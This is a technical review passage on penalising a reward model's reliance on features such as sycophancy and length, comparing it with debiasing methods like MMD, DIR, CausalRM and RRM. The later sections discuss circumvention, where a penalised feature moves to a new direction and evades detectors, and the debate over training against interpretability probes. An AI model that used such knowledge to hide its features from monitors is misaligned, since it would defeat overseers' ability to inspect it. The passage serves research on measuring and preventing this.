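A theory that assumes a linear readout and fixed activations evidently predicts the results of this experiment poorly. Under these assumptions, the Shuffle and Noise penalties differ from Gradient × Input only by a constant factor and should help, but both did poorly on OLMo. Preventative steering helped on OLMo, although the theory predicts that a constant shift of the activations has no effect.

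The constant factors may explain part of the difference. For Shuffle, the factor is twice the variance of the coordinate, while for Gradient × Input it is the average squared coordinate, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Suppose the coordinate averages 3 in the training responses and has a standard deviation of 0.2, because the responses hardly differ in sycophancy. The factors are then 0.08 and 9.04, so at the same $\lambda$ the Shuffle penalty would be more than 100 times weaker. A much larger $\lambda$ could make up for this in a linear readout, so it would be useful to compare the penalties when they start at equal strength.

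Fel and colleagues suspect instead that the unsuccessful methods need some sign of the behaviour in the data, whereas Gradient × Input and preventative steering change the gradient's direction so strongly that training updates the model only in directions unrelated to sycophancy. They cite *Shifting the Gradient*, in which Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on deliberately malicious answers. Without a defence, the gradient pushed the activations further along an "evil" direction. Adding that direction to the activations during training reversed the push, while inoculation prompts reduced it to nearly zero.

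Grant and colleagues then changed this part of the gradient directly. Forcing its sign made the model acquire more or less of the trait, as they had predicted, so it does affect what the model learns. But removing it weakened, without eliminating, the protection that preventative steering gave, and it left the protection from inoculation prompts intact. The methods that shifted the gradient most also didn't always protect best, so the gradient is at most part of the explanation. The experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning on examples that openly showed the trait, whereas in OLMo's pairs the trait is hidden, if it is there at all. Nor is it clear from this explanation why Shuffle and Noise fail, since they also add a gradient of their own.

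Grant and colleagues also measured a side effect that average benchmark scores could miss. When all the malicious answers were in capital letters, a model trained without defences wrote 99% of its text in capitals. Preventative steering reduced this to 51% and inoculation prompting to 55%, at settings where the defences cut maliciousness by more than half. Both methods therefore also suppressed a harmless habit that occurred in the same examples. A penalty on sycophancy might similarly suppress politeness or willingness to follow instructions.

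The location of the changes raises a further doubt about reliance. Fel and colleagues took the ordinary DPO model and replaced some of its blocks with those of a model trained with the penalty. Replacing five consecutive blocks that ended at or just after block 17, where the penalty acted, produced about 75% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed the average benchmark score by no more than 0.6 points. Replacing single blocks above the penalty produced none of the reduction.

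The important changes were mostly in the blocks that compute the activations. If the penalty had taught the readout to ignore sycophancy, one would expect them in the blocks above block 17, which are the readout. Gradient × Input permits changes to the activations because shrinking the coordinate also lowers the penalty. Sycophancy remained detectable in the activations after training, so the model didn't simply erase it. But the model may less often produce the activations that lead to giving in, while the readout responds to them as before. Treating the coordinate as a constant in the penalty would help separate these explanations.

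A model trained with DPO is its own reward model, so its sycophancy rate gives information about the reward. For example, if the chance of giving in on one question rises from 12% to 32%, its log-odds rise by 1.24, and in standard DPO the implicit reward is $1.24\beta$ higher for giving in than for holding firm. If the chance stays at 12%, the implicit reward is the same for both replies. The results therefore suggest that the penalised model's implicit reward was barely higher for giving in to these challenges than for holding firm.

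These results don't establish that the model ignored agreement. A reply that gives in to the user is also wrong, so a model can keep its answer either because agreement no longer counts or because correctness counts for more. The test also records only correct answers that become wrong, so a model that rejected every correction would get a perfect score, and benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics would not reveal the problem. The direction came from conversations in the same format as the test, so success on the test is weak evidence that the penalty also reduces flattery or agreement with a user's opinions. A better test would include challenges to wrong answers, where the model should change its answer, and flattery of the kind that Papadatos and Freedman measured.

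Fel and colleagues used random directions as controls for steering and filtering, and the penalty needs the same control. More training runs would also strengthen the evidence, since the run they describe in most detail used a single random seed.

The source of the comparison also matters, because Goodfire's researchers chose the direction, baselines and settings, and their own new method came first. The company develops methods for training models through their internal representations. In the researchers' favour, several of the baselines that did poorly come from Goodfire's own earlier work, and the company links to a public code repository. The evidence for the increase in sycophancy is stronger, because Blank and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia had already found it.

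### The missing test from reward model to assistant

In the OLMo experiments, the penalty was applied to the same model that answered the questions, whereas many developers train a separate reward model. Literature searches found no study that penalises attribution in a separate reward model, trains an assistant on its scores and then measures the assistant's behaviour. Papadatos and Freedman come closest, but they subtracted a probe's score rather than penalising attribution, and they selected responses rather than training an assistant.

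The OLMo result can't fill this gap. Razin and colleagues showed that explicit and implicit reward models can learn different things from the same pairs, and it isn't known whether an explicit reward model would learn sycophancy from OLMo's data.

Reinforcement learning can also magnify a small remaining reliance. Take the earlier example in which raters sometimes favoured agreement for its own sake, and suppose that an assistant can give two equally good responses to a prompt, one of which scores 1 higher on agreement, and that it initially gives the more agreeable one 12% of the time. Under the standard objective with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{w_2/\beta}$:

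| Reward model | Weight on agreement | Agreeable response after training |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.41 | 89% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.15 | 38% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.02 | 14% |

The weaker penalty removes almost two-thirds of the reward model's reliance on the unwanted feature, but the assistant still becomes three times as likely to give the agreeable response. Someone who audited only the reward model could easily conclude that the penalty had worked.

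This calculation leaves out that, during reinforcement learning, a real assistant writes responses unlike those in the preference pairs. The penalty constrains the reward model only on the responses it saw in training. If the reward model still relies on agreement when scoring other responses, the assistant has an incentive to write them. It might also learn to exploit another feature that the reward model overvalues, such as length or a confident tone.

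A convincing experiment would train two reward models on the same pairs, one with the penalty and one with an equally strong penalty along a random direction. Researchers would first edit responses to check that the models differ in how much they rely on agreement with the user and in little else. They would then train the same assistant against each model, with the same limit on how far it may move from its starting point. They would measure whether each assistant gives in to wrong challenges, accepts valid corrections and performs as well on ordinary tasks. The results would be useful to developers because OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o update's increased sycophancy to changes in the reward signals.

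## Benchmark comparisons with penalties and data methods that use no attribution

Researchers have tested several other remedies on separate reward models, and have often also trained an assistant on the corrected scores. Some of these methods penalise a statistical association between the unwanted feature and the score. Others restrict which activations can affect the score, change the training pairs, or correct a reward model after training. None of these methods estimates how much the score depends on the feature, so even on the same pairs they can favour a different reward model than an attribution penalty does.

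### Penalising association with the score

Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by the unwanted feature, for example by length, and penalise differences between the bins' scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda\sum_{k,k'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_k(r),\,P_{k'}(r)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $P_k(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $k$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and, with common settings, is zero only when they are identical.

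A score can correlate with a feature without relying on it. In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy dataset, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opens 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If quality is 1 for preferred responses and 0 for rejected ones, responses with the phrase have an average quality of 0.8, and those without it 0.2. If the score is $w_1\cdot\text{quality} + w_2\cdot\text{phrase}$, the two groups' average scores differ by $0.6\,w_1 + w_2$, which is still $0.6\,w_1$ when the score doesn't rely on the phrase ($w_2 = 0$).

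A reward model with weights (2.20, 0) gives the phrase no weight but still has a gap of 1.32, so this penalty applies. Closing the gap by changing only $w_2$ would require a weight of −1.32 on the phrase. Of two equally good responses, the one with the phrase would then have only a 21% chance of being preferred. An attribution penalty would not change the weights (2.20, 0).

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence between score and feature is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. It is necessary only if the part of the response that the feature doesn't affect is independent of the feature, as in their causal diagram. In the sycophancy dataset, correctness and the phrase are correlated by design.

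A second, conditional version avoids this problem by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. In the example, quality is the same within each group, so the gap is just $w_2$. The conditional version also worked better in practice. Wang and colleagues trained assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and generated 50 responses to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

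This measure can exaggerate the improvement, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a drop from 99.8% to 96.8% of responses would be enough to produce the conditional result.

The conditional penalty can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On film reviews that mentioned one of the tracked concepts, average accuracy was 74% with the ordinary reward model, 58% with the conditional penalty and 88% with the unconditional penalty. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised average accuracy from 70% to about 98%.

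### Kernels and correlations in PRISM

Ye and colleagues handle several features at once with a method called PRISM. For one pair, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\Delta-\lambda_1\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{-d_j^2/\omega_j^2}\Big)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the preference margin, $\Phi_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is the difference between the two responses' values. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how similar two values must be to count as close. The correlations come from the whole training batch.

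The exponential is largest when the two responses match on a feature. These pairs need a larger margin to reach the same loss, so training gives them more weight. The effect is small because Ye and colleagues never raise $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, and even at 0.1 the gradient for a perfectly matched pair with equal scores is only 5% larger. Like the unconditional MMD penalty, the correlation term discourages even deserved associations, but it detects only linear ones.

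Simple rules measure length and lexical diversity, and GPT-4o scores features such as sycophancy, creativity, and helpfulness. The loss therefore discourages the reward from correlating with creativity and helpfulness, which users usually want.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. An ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored 83.6%, and the best competing method listed scored 87.0%. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to content and style, PRISM scored 71.0% and the next best model scored 70.1%.

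Ye and colleagues report near-zero correlations between PRISM's scores and length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet PRISM's accuracy was 90.6% on the easy pairs and 46.9% on the hard ones, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 53.0% on the hard pairs. PRISM therefore still seems to respond to style, perhaps through formatting, which its training did not penalise.

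### Limiting the information about a feature

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that correlation penalties miss nonlinear dependence and that MMD can erase real differences between groups of responses. They penalise mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier $q$ alongside the reward model. From the difference $\Delta h_i$ between the final activations of the two responses in pair $i$, the classifier predicts a label $b_i$, such as whether the preferred response is longer. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

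$$\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big]$$

The first term is high when the classifier predicts each pair's own label well. The second is the average for labels drawn from the whole batch. If the classifier can only guess, the terms cancel. If the labels are evenly split and the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.9 each time, the penalty is 1.10. (The paper prints the loss with the opposite sign, which would reward the dependence, but its text makes clear that training should reduce it.)

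This limits what the model encodes, which is stricter than limiting what it relies on. A reward model that encodes length without using it would still incur the penalty. If the activations contained no information about length, the score couldn't depend on it, but the classifier only estimates how much information they contain.

The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better. The original correlation is still notable because the preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

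DIR worked better on planted features. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into 80% of their training pairs, in the preferred response 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the rejected responses in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, while DIR's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%. In a test of formatting, an ordinary reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and DIR in 51.2%. Removing the biased pairs, about 2% of the training data, also reduced this rate to 49.0% but lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

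After PPO, a Llama 3.1 assistant trained with DIR averaged 66.20% on nine benchmarks, up from 62.83% before training. Most of the gain came from a trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.64% to 55.86%. The average on the other eight rose by only 0.9 points. Li and colleagues also report that another language model, comparing responses to difficult user requests, gave the assistant a 54.3% win rate over the baseline, with responses that were 10% shorter.

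*GUARD* (2025) also penalises mutual information, using adversarial training to make reward scores independent of sensitive categories. It reports near-neutral results on two social-stereotype benchmarks, and smaller disparities between categories after PPO.

### Splitting the reward model's activations

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length:

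$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)+r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

Training encourages the length output to correlate with length and discourages the quality output from doing so. Developers then train the assistant on the quality output alone. Like other association penalties, this one can remove part of the quality signal if better answers tend to be longer.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate the features without naming them. Their method, CausalRM, maps the final activation to two shorter vectors, $z^c$ with 128 numbers and $z^{nc}$ with 512. Only $z^c$ affects the score. The objective is

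$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}-\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}+\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}_c+\lambda_{nc}\,\mathrm{KL}_{nc}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for scores computed from $z^c$. An adversary learns to predict the same preferences from $z^{nc}$, with loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, while the rest of the model learns to make this difficult. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$ requires the two vectors together to preserve the original activation. The KL terms limit how much information each vector carries.

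This objective doesn't identify length as unwanted. If length predicts preference in the training data, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of $z^{nc}$. Then mainly the limit on information in $z^c$ keeps length from affecting the score, but that limit applies equally to quality. If quality and agreement always occur together, the objective doesn't determine which one belongs in $z^c$.

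Yang and colleagues prove that the wanted factors can be recovered under certain conditions. One condition is that unwanted features vary between environments, such as different data sources, while the learned vector stays independent of the environment. But their training algorithm uses no environment labels to enforce this independence.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test of how much rewards varied with length. Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred answers to mathematics problems by length, averaged the normalised rewards in each group, and took the standard deviation of these averages. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. CausalRM's figure rose to 0.14 without the split and 0.13 without the adversary, so both parts mattered, even though the theory doesn't fully explain why.

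All the preferred answers in this test are correct solutions, so it is more reasonable to aim for the same average score in every group than it would be for general chat. But the groups contain answers to different problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if all the scores for one problem shift by a constant. A stronger test would change the length of an answer and compare its scores before and after. The ordinary reward models in this experiment also mostly favoured shorter answers, so the result provides little evidence about a preference for long ones.

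Yang and colleagues also tested a planted opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", which they treat as a form of sycophancy although it doesn't express agreement. Accuracy on altered dialogue pairs was 59.2% for an ordinary reward model, 66.7% for ODIN, 67.1% for MMD and 70.6% for CausalRM.

One test of whether CausalRM had kept a wanted feature was to replace the final answer in correct mathematics solutions with a wrong one. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. After PPO, the assistant trained with CausalRM correctly answered 89.6% of problems from unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks, compared with 83.1% for the assistant trained with the ordinary model.

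*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that estimates hidden variables, both wanted and unwanted, from the text and then uses them to train the reward model. Ng and colleagues report that the method reduces reliance on unwanted features in both synthetic and real datasets.

### Changing the training pairs

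Developers can also add pairs in which the unwanted feature shouldn't decide the outcome. They can label some of these as ties, which adds the following loss for a pair with preference margin $\Delta$:

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)\;\approx\;\ln 2+\Delta^2/8$$

For small margins, where the approximation holds, the tie penalises the squared effect of the unwanted feature on the score if the two responses differ only in that feature. This is almost the same as an attribution penalty, except that it uses a change to the text instead of a change to an activation.

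Pairs that differ only in length are hard to write because a longer version often contains more information, as with Reber and colleagues' list about solid-state drives. Labelling the two versions as tied would teach a reward model to ignore useful information as well as length.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid rewriting by giving each prompt responses that belong to other prompts. Each training example contributes its own two responses and four from two other examples, which form 15 possible pairs:

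1. The original pair keeps its label.
2. In eight pairs, a response to the prompt wins against a response to another prompt.
3. In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the pair is a tie.

Suppose that preferred responses often use bold text. In the tied pairs, bold text gives a response no advantage, and in the mixed pairs it appears about equally often on the winning and losing sides. A reward model that relies only on bold text would therefore fit most of the data poorly. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. When they used the reward models to train assistants with DPO, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval-2 rose from 33.46% to 52.49%.

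Training on these ties also discourages the model from rewarding features that improve a response to any prompt, such as clear grammar, because the better-written of two irrelevant responses no longer wins. It has less effect on whether the model rewards agreement with the user, which depends on the prompt. A response that agreed with one user usually doesn't agree with another who asked about something else, so the model doesn't learn from the tie to ignore agreement.

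*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that adds rewritten responses to the training data. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of them. The better version is labelled as preferred. Crome also pairs both versions with an unrelated question and labels them as tied. If making a response clearer also made it longer, the first pair could teach the reward model to favour length, but the tie indicates that the extra length has no value when the content is irrelevant. Crome keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

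Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improves results on RewardBench by up to 5.4% on average, 13.18% in safety and 7.19% in reasoning, though their introduction puts the average gain at up to 4.5%. They also report that it is more robust than the baselines on reWordBench, which rewords test examples without changing their meaning. When they used Crome to choose the best of several responses, it gave consistent gains across different numbers of candidates on RewardBench, school mathematics problems and a safety benchmark. Larger sets are more likely to contain unusual responses that a reward model overrates, so these consistent gains are useful evidence of robustness. But the method also adds many examples of good and bad answers, which could improve the reward model without reducing its reliance on any particular unwanted feature.

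### Correcting a finished reward model

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token. Li and colleagues tested

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-0.001\cdot\mathrm{length}(y)$$

during PPO. The Llama 3.1 assistant's average score fell from 62.83% to 61.36%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83.93% to 75.97%. Another assistant improved slightly, from 55.68% to 56.54% on average. The same deduction applies whether a response is padded or needs its length.

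A developer can instead edit the activations each time the model scores a response. If $v$ is a unit-length concept direction and $c$ is a fixed reference value, the edit is

$$z' = z-\big(\langle z,v\rangle-c\big)\,v$$

All responses then have the same coordinate along $v$. Karvonen and Marks used a similar edit to reduce race and gender gaps in hiring decisions, but Fein and colleagues couldn't remove reward models' preference for agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects.

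An edit also can't add what the model failed to learn. In the reward model with weights of 1.10 on both quality and agreement, removing agreement leaves the quality weight at 1.10. The model then gives the better of two responses that differ by 1 in quality a 75% chance of being preferred, compared with 90% after training with an attribution penalty.

### Requirements and legitimate uses of a feature

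The methods differ in what a developer must know and provide. All of them require training the reward model, except those that correct a finished model.

| Method | Must the feature be named? | Examples needed beyond the preference pairs | Internal access | If the feature is sometimes legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Yes | A set of examples with and without the feature | Activations and gradients | Discourages reliance everywhere, but allows deserved correlation |
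| MMD, PRISM | Yes | A feature value for every training response | Scores only | Can discourage deserved correlation |
| DIR | Yes | A feature label for every pair | Final activations | Discourages encoding the feature at all |
| ODIN | Yes, length | None, since length can be counted | An added output | Can remove quality that correlates with length |
| CausalRM | No | None | Final activations and added layers | Depends on which features enter $z^c$ |
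| RRM | No | Responses moved between prompts | None | Keeps preferences that depend on the prompt |
| Crome | No, but a language model lists wanted qualities | Rewritten responses and unrelated questions | None | Can keep the feature's value where it improves a listed quality |
| Subtracting length | Yes | None | None | Deducts the same amount in every case |
| Activation edit | Yes | A set of examples with and without the feature | Activations at every use | Removes the feature's direct effect everywhere |

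An attribution penalty needs few labels. Fel and colleagues found a sycophancy direction for OLMo from 4,706 conversations, whereas an MMD penalty would have needed a sycophancy label for each of the roughly 250,000 training responses. This difference hardly matters for length, which is easy to count, but it matters more for sycophancy, because a person or a language model must judge each response.

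If longer answers are better only because they contain more correct information, an attribution penalty along an accurate length direction still lets the reward model value that information, whereas an association penalty may not. The attribution penalty's main weakness is that it also discourages the model from rewarding length when a user asks for it, as in a request for a 500-word essay, unless a conditional rule exempts such prompts. RRM and Crome don't need such a rule, because the original pairs can still teach the model when a prompt calls for a long answer. But the model may also learn to favour needless length if raters favoured it in those pairs.

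The published results don't show whether these methods work better or worse than attribution penalties. Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues compare their methods with ordinary reward models or other debiasing methods, but not with a penalty on attribution. Fel and colleagues' baselines on OLMo included none of the association penalties, split representations or augmented datasets. Scores from separate papers can't be compared directly because the language models and training data differ. RewardBench also measures overall accuracy, which can rise even if a reward model relies on length or agreement as much as before.

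It is therefore unknown whether an attribution penalty reduces reliance more than a conditional MMD penalty or a set of tied pairs for the same loss of accuracy. The answer may depend on the feature. Length can be measured without annotation and varies widely across the training pairs, so methods that need less compute could do as well. But sycophancy is so rare in OLMo's preference data that methods that depend on labels or comparisons within the pairs would have few examples to learn from, while an attribution penalty can take its direction from other conversations.

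## What becomes of the penalised feature inside the trained model

An attribution penalty measures reliance along one direction at one layer, and training lowers this measurement. It can fall because the score stops depending on the feature, or because the model now encodes the feature along another direction, where the penalty doesn't act. In the second case, the model may still rely on the feature, and a detector built before training may no longer find it. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention. They avoid the more common word "obfuscation" because it suggests that the model intends to hide something, whereas gradient descent only changes the model in whatever way still lowers the loss.

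### Why the loss brings the feature back

Fel and colleagues explain the process with a linear model in which an encoder computes the activation and a readout turns it into a score. They delete the unwanted feature's direction from the activation, which has the same effect as an extremely strong penalty, and continue training. The encoder's weights on the unwanted feature then change at the rate

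$$\dot W_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}(\delta\,x_u)$$

Here $x_u$ is the unwanted feature, $W_u$ holds the encoder's weights on it, and $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score. The readout has weights $w$, and $P$ deletes the chosen direction, so $Pw$ is the part of the readout that remains. The average $\mathbb{E}(\delta\,x_u)$ is nonzero whenever the feature could still correct some of the model's errors, so the encoder immediately starts writing the feature again, along the direction the readout already uses for the wanted features. In a simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and the readout's input rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

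The same thing can happen in the reward model with weights of 1.10 on both quality and agreement. Suppose an encoder writes quality to the first coordinate of the activation and agreement to the second, and a very strong penalty reduces the second weight to zero. The margin on the training pairs drops from 2.20 to 1.10, and the predicted probability from 90% to 75%. The model can regain the lost margin by giving quality more weight or by adding some agreement to the first coordinate.

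Gradient descent does both. If the encoder and the readout learn at the same rate, training ends with a score that rises by 1.80 per unit of quality and by 0.40 per unit of agreement. The penalty is zero throughout training because the second coordinate still has no weight. When the better answer disagrees with the user, the model gives it an 80% chance of being preferred, compared with 90% for a model that doesn't use agreement. The penalty has therefore removed almost two-thirds of the model's reliance on agreement, although its value of zero would suggest that none remains.

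The model stops rebuilding the agreement feature once it fits the preference pairs, because no errors remain that the feature could correct. But if raters favour agreement for its own sake, quality can't explain all their choices, so the loss keeps rewarding agreement until the model has rebuilt the feature.

### Recomputing the direction on Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues saw the same movement when they trained all of DINOv2 on Waterbirds. They tracked the background direction by recomputing the difference of means on the same paired images. Without a penalty, the direction barely moved. A penalty fixed along the original direction raised worst-group accuracy, but the background direction moved away from the original, so the penalty missed part of the feature.

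Refreshing the direction during training, as in the OLMo run, limits this escape. To find out how often the direction needs refreshing, the researchers applied a Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer and refreshed the direction every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps. At every step they also measured the attribution along the current direction, while the penalty used the direction from the latest refresh.

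This attribution fell sharply after each refresh and could then grow again. With a refresh every 50 steps, it had little time to grow and declined from one period to the next. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. When refreshes were further apart, the attribution recovered more between them, accuracy dipped more after each one, and improvements took longer.

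The rise from 85% to 95% is between earlier and later steps of the same runs, so additional training may explain some of it. But the sudden drop in attribution at each refresh is hard to explain any other way, and the results are averages over ten runs.

No single refresh interval suits every model. The feature returns faster when the learning rate is high or when the penalty lowers task performance a lot. Each refresh also removes whatever the model had gained from the rebuilt feature, so training again favours rebuilding it.

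Refreshing can also affect wanted features, because the rebuilt feature shares their direction. In the two-feature example, agreement now moves the activation along (0.29, 1), which overlaps with the coordinate for quality. Fel and colleagues trained a small simulated network and deleted the unwanted feature's current direction at regular intervals. When the intervals were 20 steps or longer, each new deletion reduced accuracy to about 50%, although the network could have reached 65% without the unwanted feature. A penalty should do less damage than a deletion, because the readout can compensate. In the example, a weight of −0.40 on the second coordinate cancels the effect of agreement and leaves the weight on quality intact.

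### Detectors after training on Waterbirds

A model that has stopped relying on a feature may still encode it. Fel and colleagues test this by changing the detector step by step. They first reuse the original unchanged, then refit a linear probe at the same layer, then a nonlinear one. One can also look for the feature at another layer or have a separate model judge the text. But a separate model recognising flattery in a response doesn't show that the trained model still encodes it.

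When DINOv2 was frozen, the penalties could change only the readout, so the original detector of the penalised feature worked as well as before. When DINOv2 was trainable and the penalty was applied at its last layer, the Gradient, SmoothGrad and Noise penalties left the detector's AUROC near 1. The penalties with the highest worst-group accuracy brought it close to chance, and a refitted nonlinear probe also failed to detect the feature.

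The encoder can lower the Gradient × Input penalty by shrinking the coordinate along the background direction. Under this penalty, the average activations for images of the same bird type with land and water backgrounds merged, whereas under the Gradient penalty they moved but stayed apart.

To confirm the explanation, the researchers scaled the part of the penalty's gradient that passes through the coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1. At 0, the software treats the coordinate as a constant, and at 1 it applies the usual penalty. For small factors, the background stayed as readable as it was without a penalty. Above a critical factor, which was lower for larger $\lambda$, the original detector abruptly failed. A strong Gradient × Input penalty is therefore more likely to remove the feature, and treating the coordinate as a constant prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty in this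 way. Integrated Gradients and Deletion also depend on the coordinate, so the encoder can lower their penalties in the same way.

The penalty's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. When Fel and colleagues moved it to block 9, the original detector had an AUROC between 0.98 and 1 with all seven measures, including Gradient × Input.

Removing a feature prevents the readout from relying on it, so removal may be harmless in a bird classifier. It is a bigger drawback in a reward model, because a developer may want to use the activations to flag flattering responses or to make an exception where agreement is appropriate. A failed probe is weak evidence of removal, since information can survive in forms that a linear probe misses. The evidence on Waterbirds is stronger than usual because the nonlinear probe had more capacity than the readout. If the probe couldn't detect the background,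 the readout probably couldn't use it either.

### The sycophancy detector on OLMo

In the sycophancy experiments, the feature partly moved but remained easy to find. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training with the penalty, while a refitted linear probe stayed at a perfect score throughout. The drop sounds small, but it means that the original detector ranked about 7% of mixed pairs wrongly instead of 2%. (A mixed pair has one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic example.)

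Fel and colleagues also split the updated sycophancy direction into a part along the original direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part grew in the first steps of training, then levelled off, and stayed the smaller of the two. Neither part aligned closely with the average difference between preferred and rejected responses (cosines below 0.1). Sycophancy therefore didn't merge with what the model was learning from the preference pairs, a risk implied by the linear model.

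AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples. Training can shift all the scores up or down without changing their order, so a developer who flags every response above a fixed score could get worse results even if AUROC stays the same. Refitting the detector also solves this, but it requires labelled examples. A model that rarely gives in will produce few new examples of giving in, so the developer would need to keep a set of old conversations and pass them through the trained model.

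### What to measure after training

The penalty's own value can't distinguish between the possible outcomes:

| What happened to the feature | Penalty along the original direction | Original detector | Refitted detector | Output when only the feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still encoded but no longer used | Low | Works | Works | Hardly changes |
| Partly moved and still used | Low | May weaken | Works | Changes |
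| Removed from the layer | Low | Fails | Fails | Hardly changes |

A detector can keep working even when the penalty has failed. In the two-feature example, the second coordinate still contains agreement exactly as before, so the original detector remains perfect while agreement adds 0.40 to the score through the first coordinate. A detector can also stop working when nothing has gone wrong, because a feature can move without affecting the output.

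Developers should judge reliance on the feature by running counterfactual tests on texts they didn't use for training or for calculating the feature's direction. These texts should vary how they express the feature, since agreement, for example, isn't tied to particular words. Refitting the detectors on the trained model then shows whether the feature has stayed, moved or disappeared.

### The dispute over training on internals

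Some people think that developers shouldn't train on such measurements at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, not on the method that produced it or the technique used to analyse that method. Developers use the analysis technique to detect misbehaviour, and in his view training on it would teach the model to defeat it. They would then be unable to see the model's workings where they most need to. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

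Mowshowitz's argument fits some attribution penalties better than others. A penalty on a detector's reading directly rewards a model for making the feature harder to detect. A Gradient penalty doesn't, because it applies to the slope of the score with respect to the feature, regardless of how strongly the activations encode that feature. A Gradient × Input penalty is closer to the case Mowshowitz warns about, since the model can lower it by shrinking the coordinate that the detector reads.

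Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues for studying these methods. He says that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than behaviour is an empirical question. Some requirements, such as that a model should act well for the right reasons, may also be easier to state in terms of internals. He takes seriously the wish to reserve interpretability for auditing finished models, but he doubts that it's ready for this and says that there are no lie detectors he trusts.

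Nanda also expects gradient descent to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. If another good solution exists, an intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn; otherwise it has to be very robust. A penalised preference model has such an alternative on pairs that quality alone can explain, because it can learn quality instead, but not on pairs in which raters really do favour agreement.

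He worries more about tools that developers retrain regularly, such as a probe retrained every 100 steps. After training a model against a frozen probe, one can probably train a new probe that works. Repeatedly retraining the probe could instead produce a model whose features are hard for any probe to read. He concedes that retraining would probably also make the method more effective. Direction refresh presents the same trade-off.

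The Waterbirds results are relevant to this worry because Fel and colleagues refreshed the direction every 100 steps in their main runs with a trainable encoder. At block 9, the background stayed readable under every attribution penalty. At the last layer, it stayed readable under Gradient but not under Gradient × Input. So refreshing alone didn't make the feature unreadable, but it also didn't stop the encoder from removing it. These runs are short, however, and in a reply to a reader Nanda predicts that continued refreshing will eventually make probing impossible.

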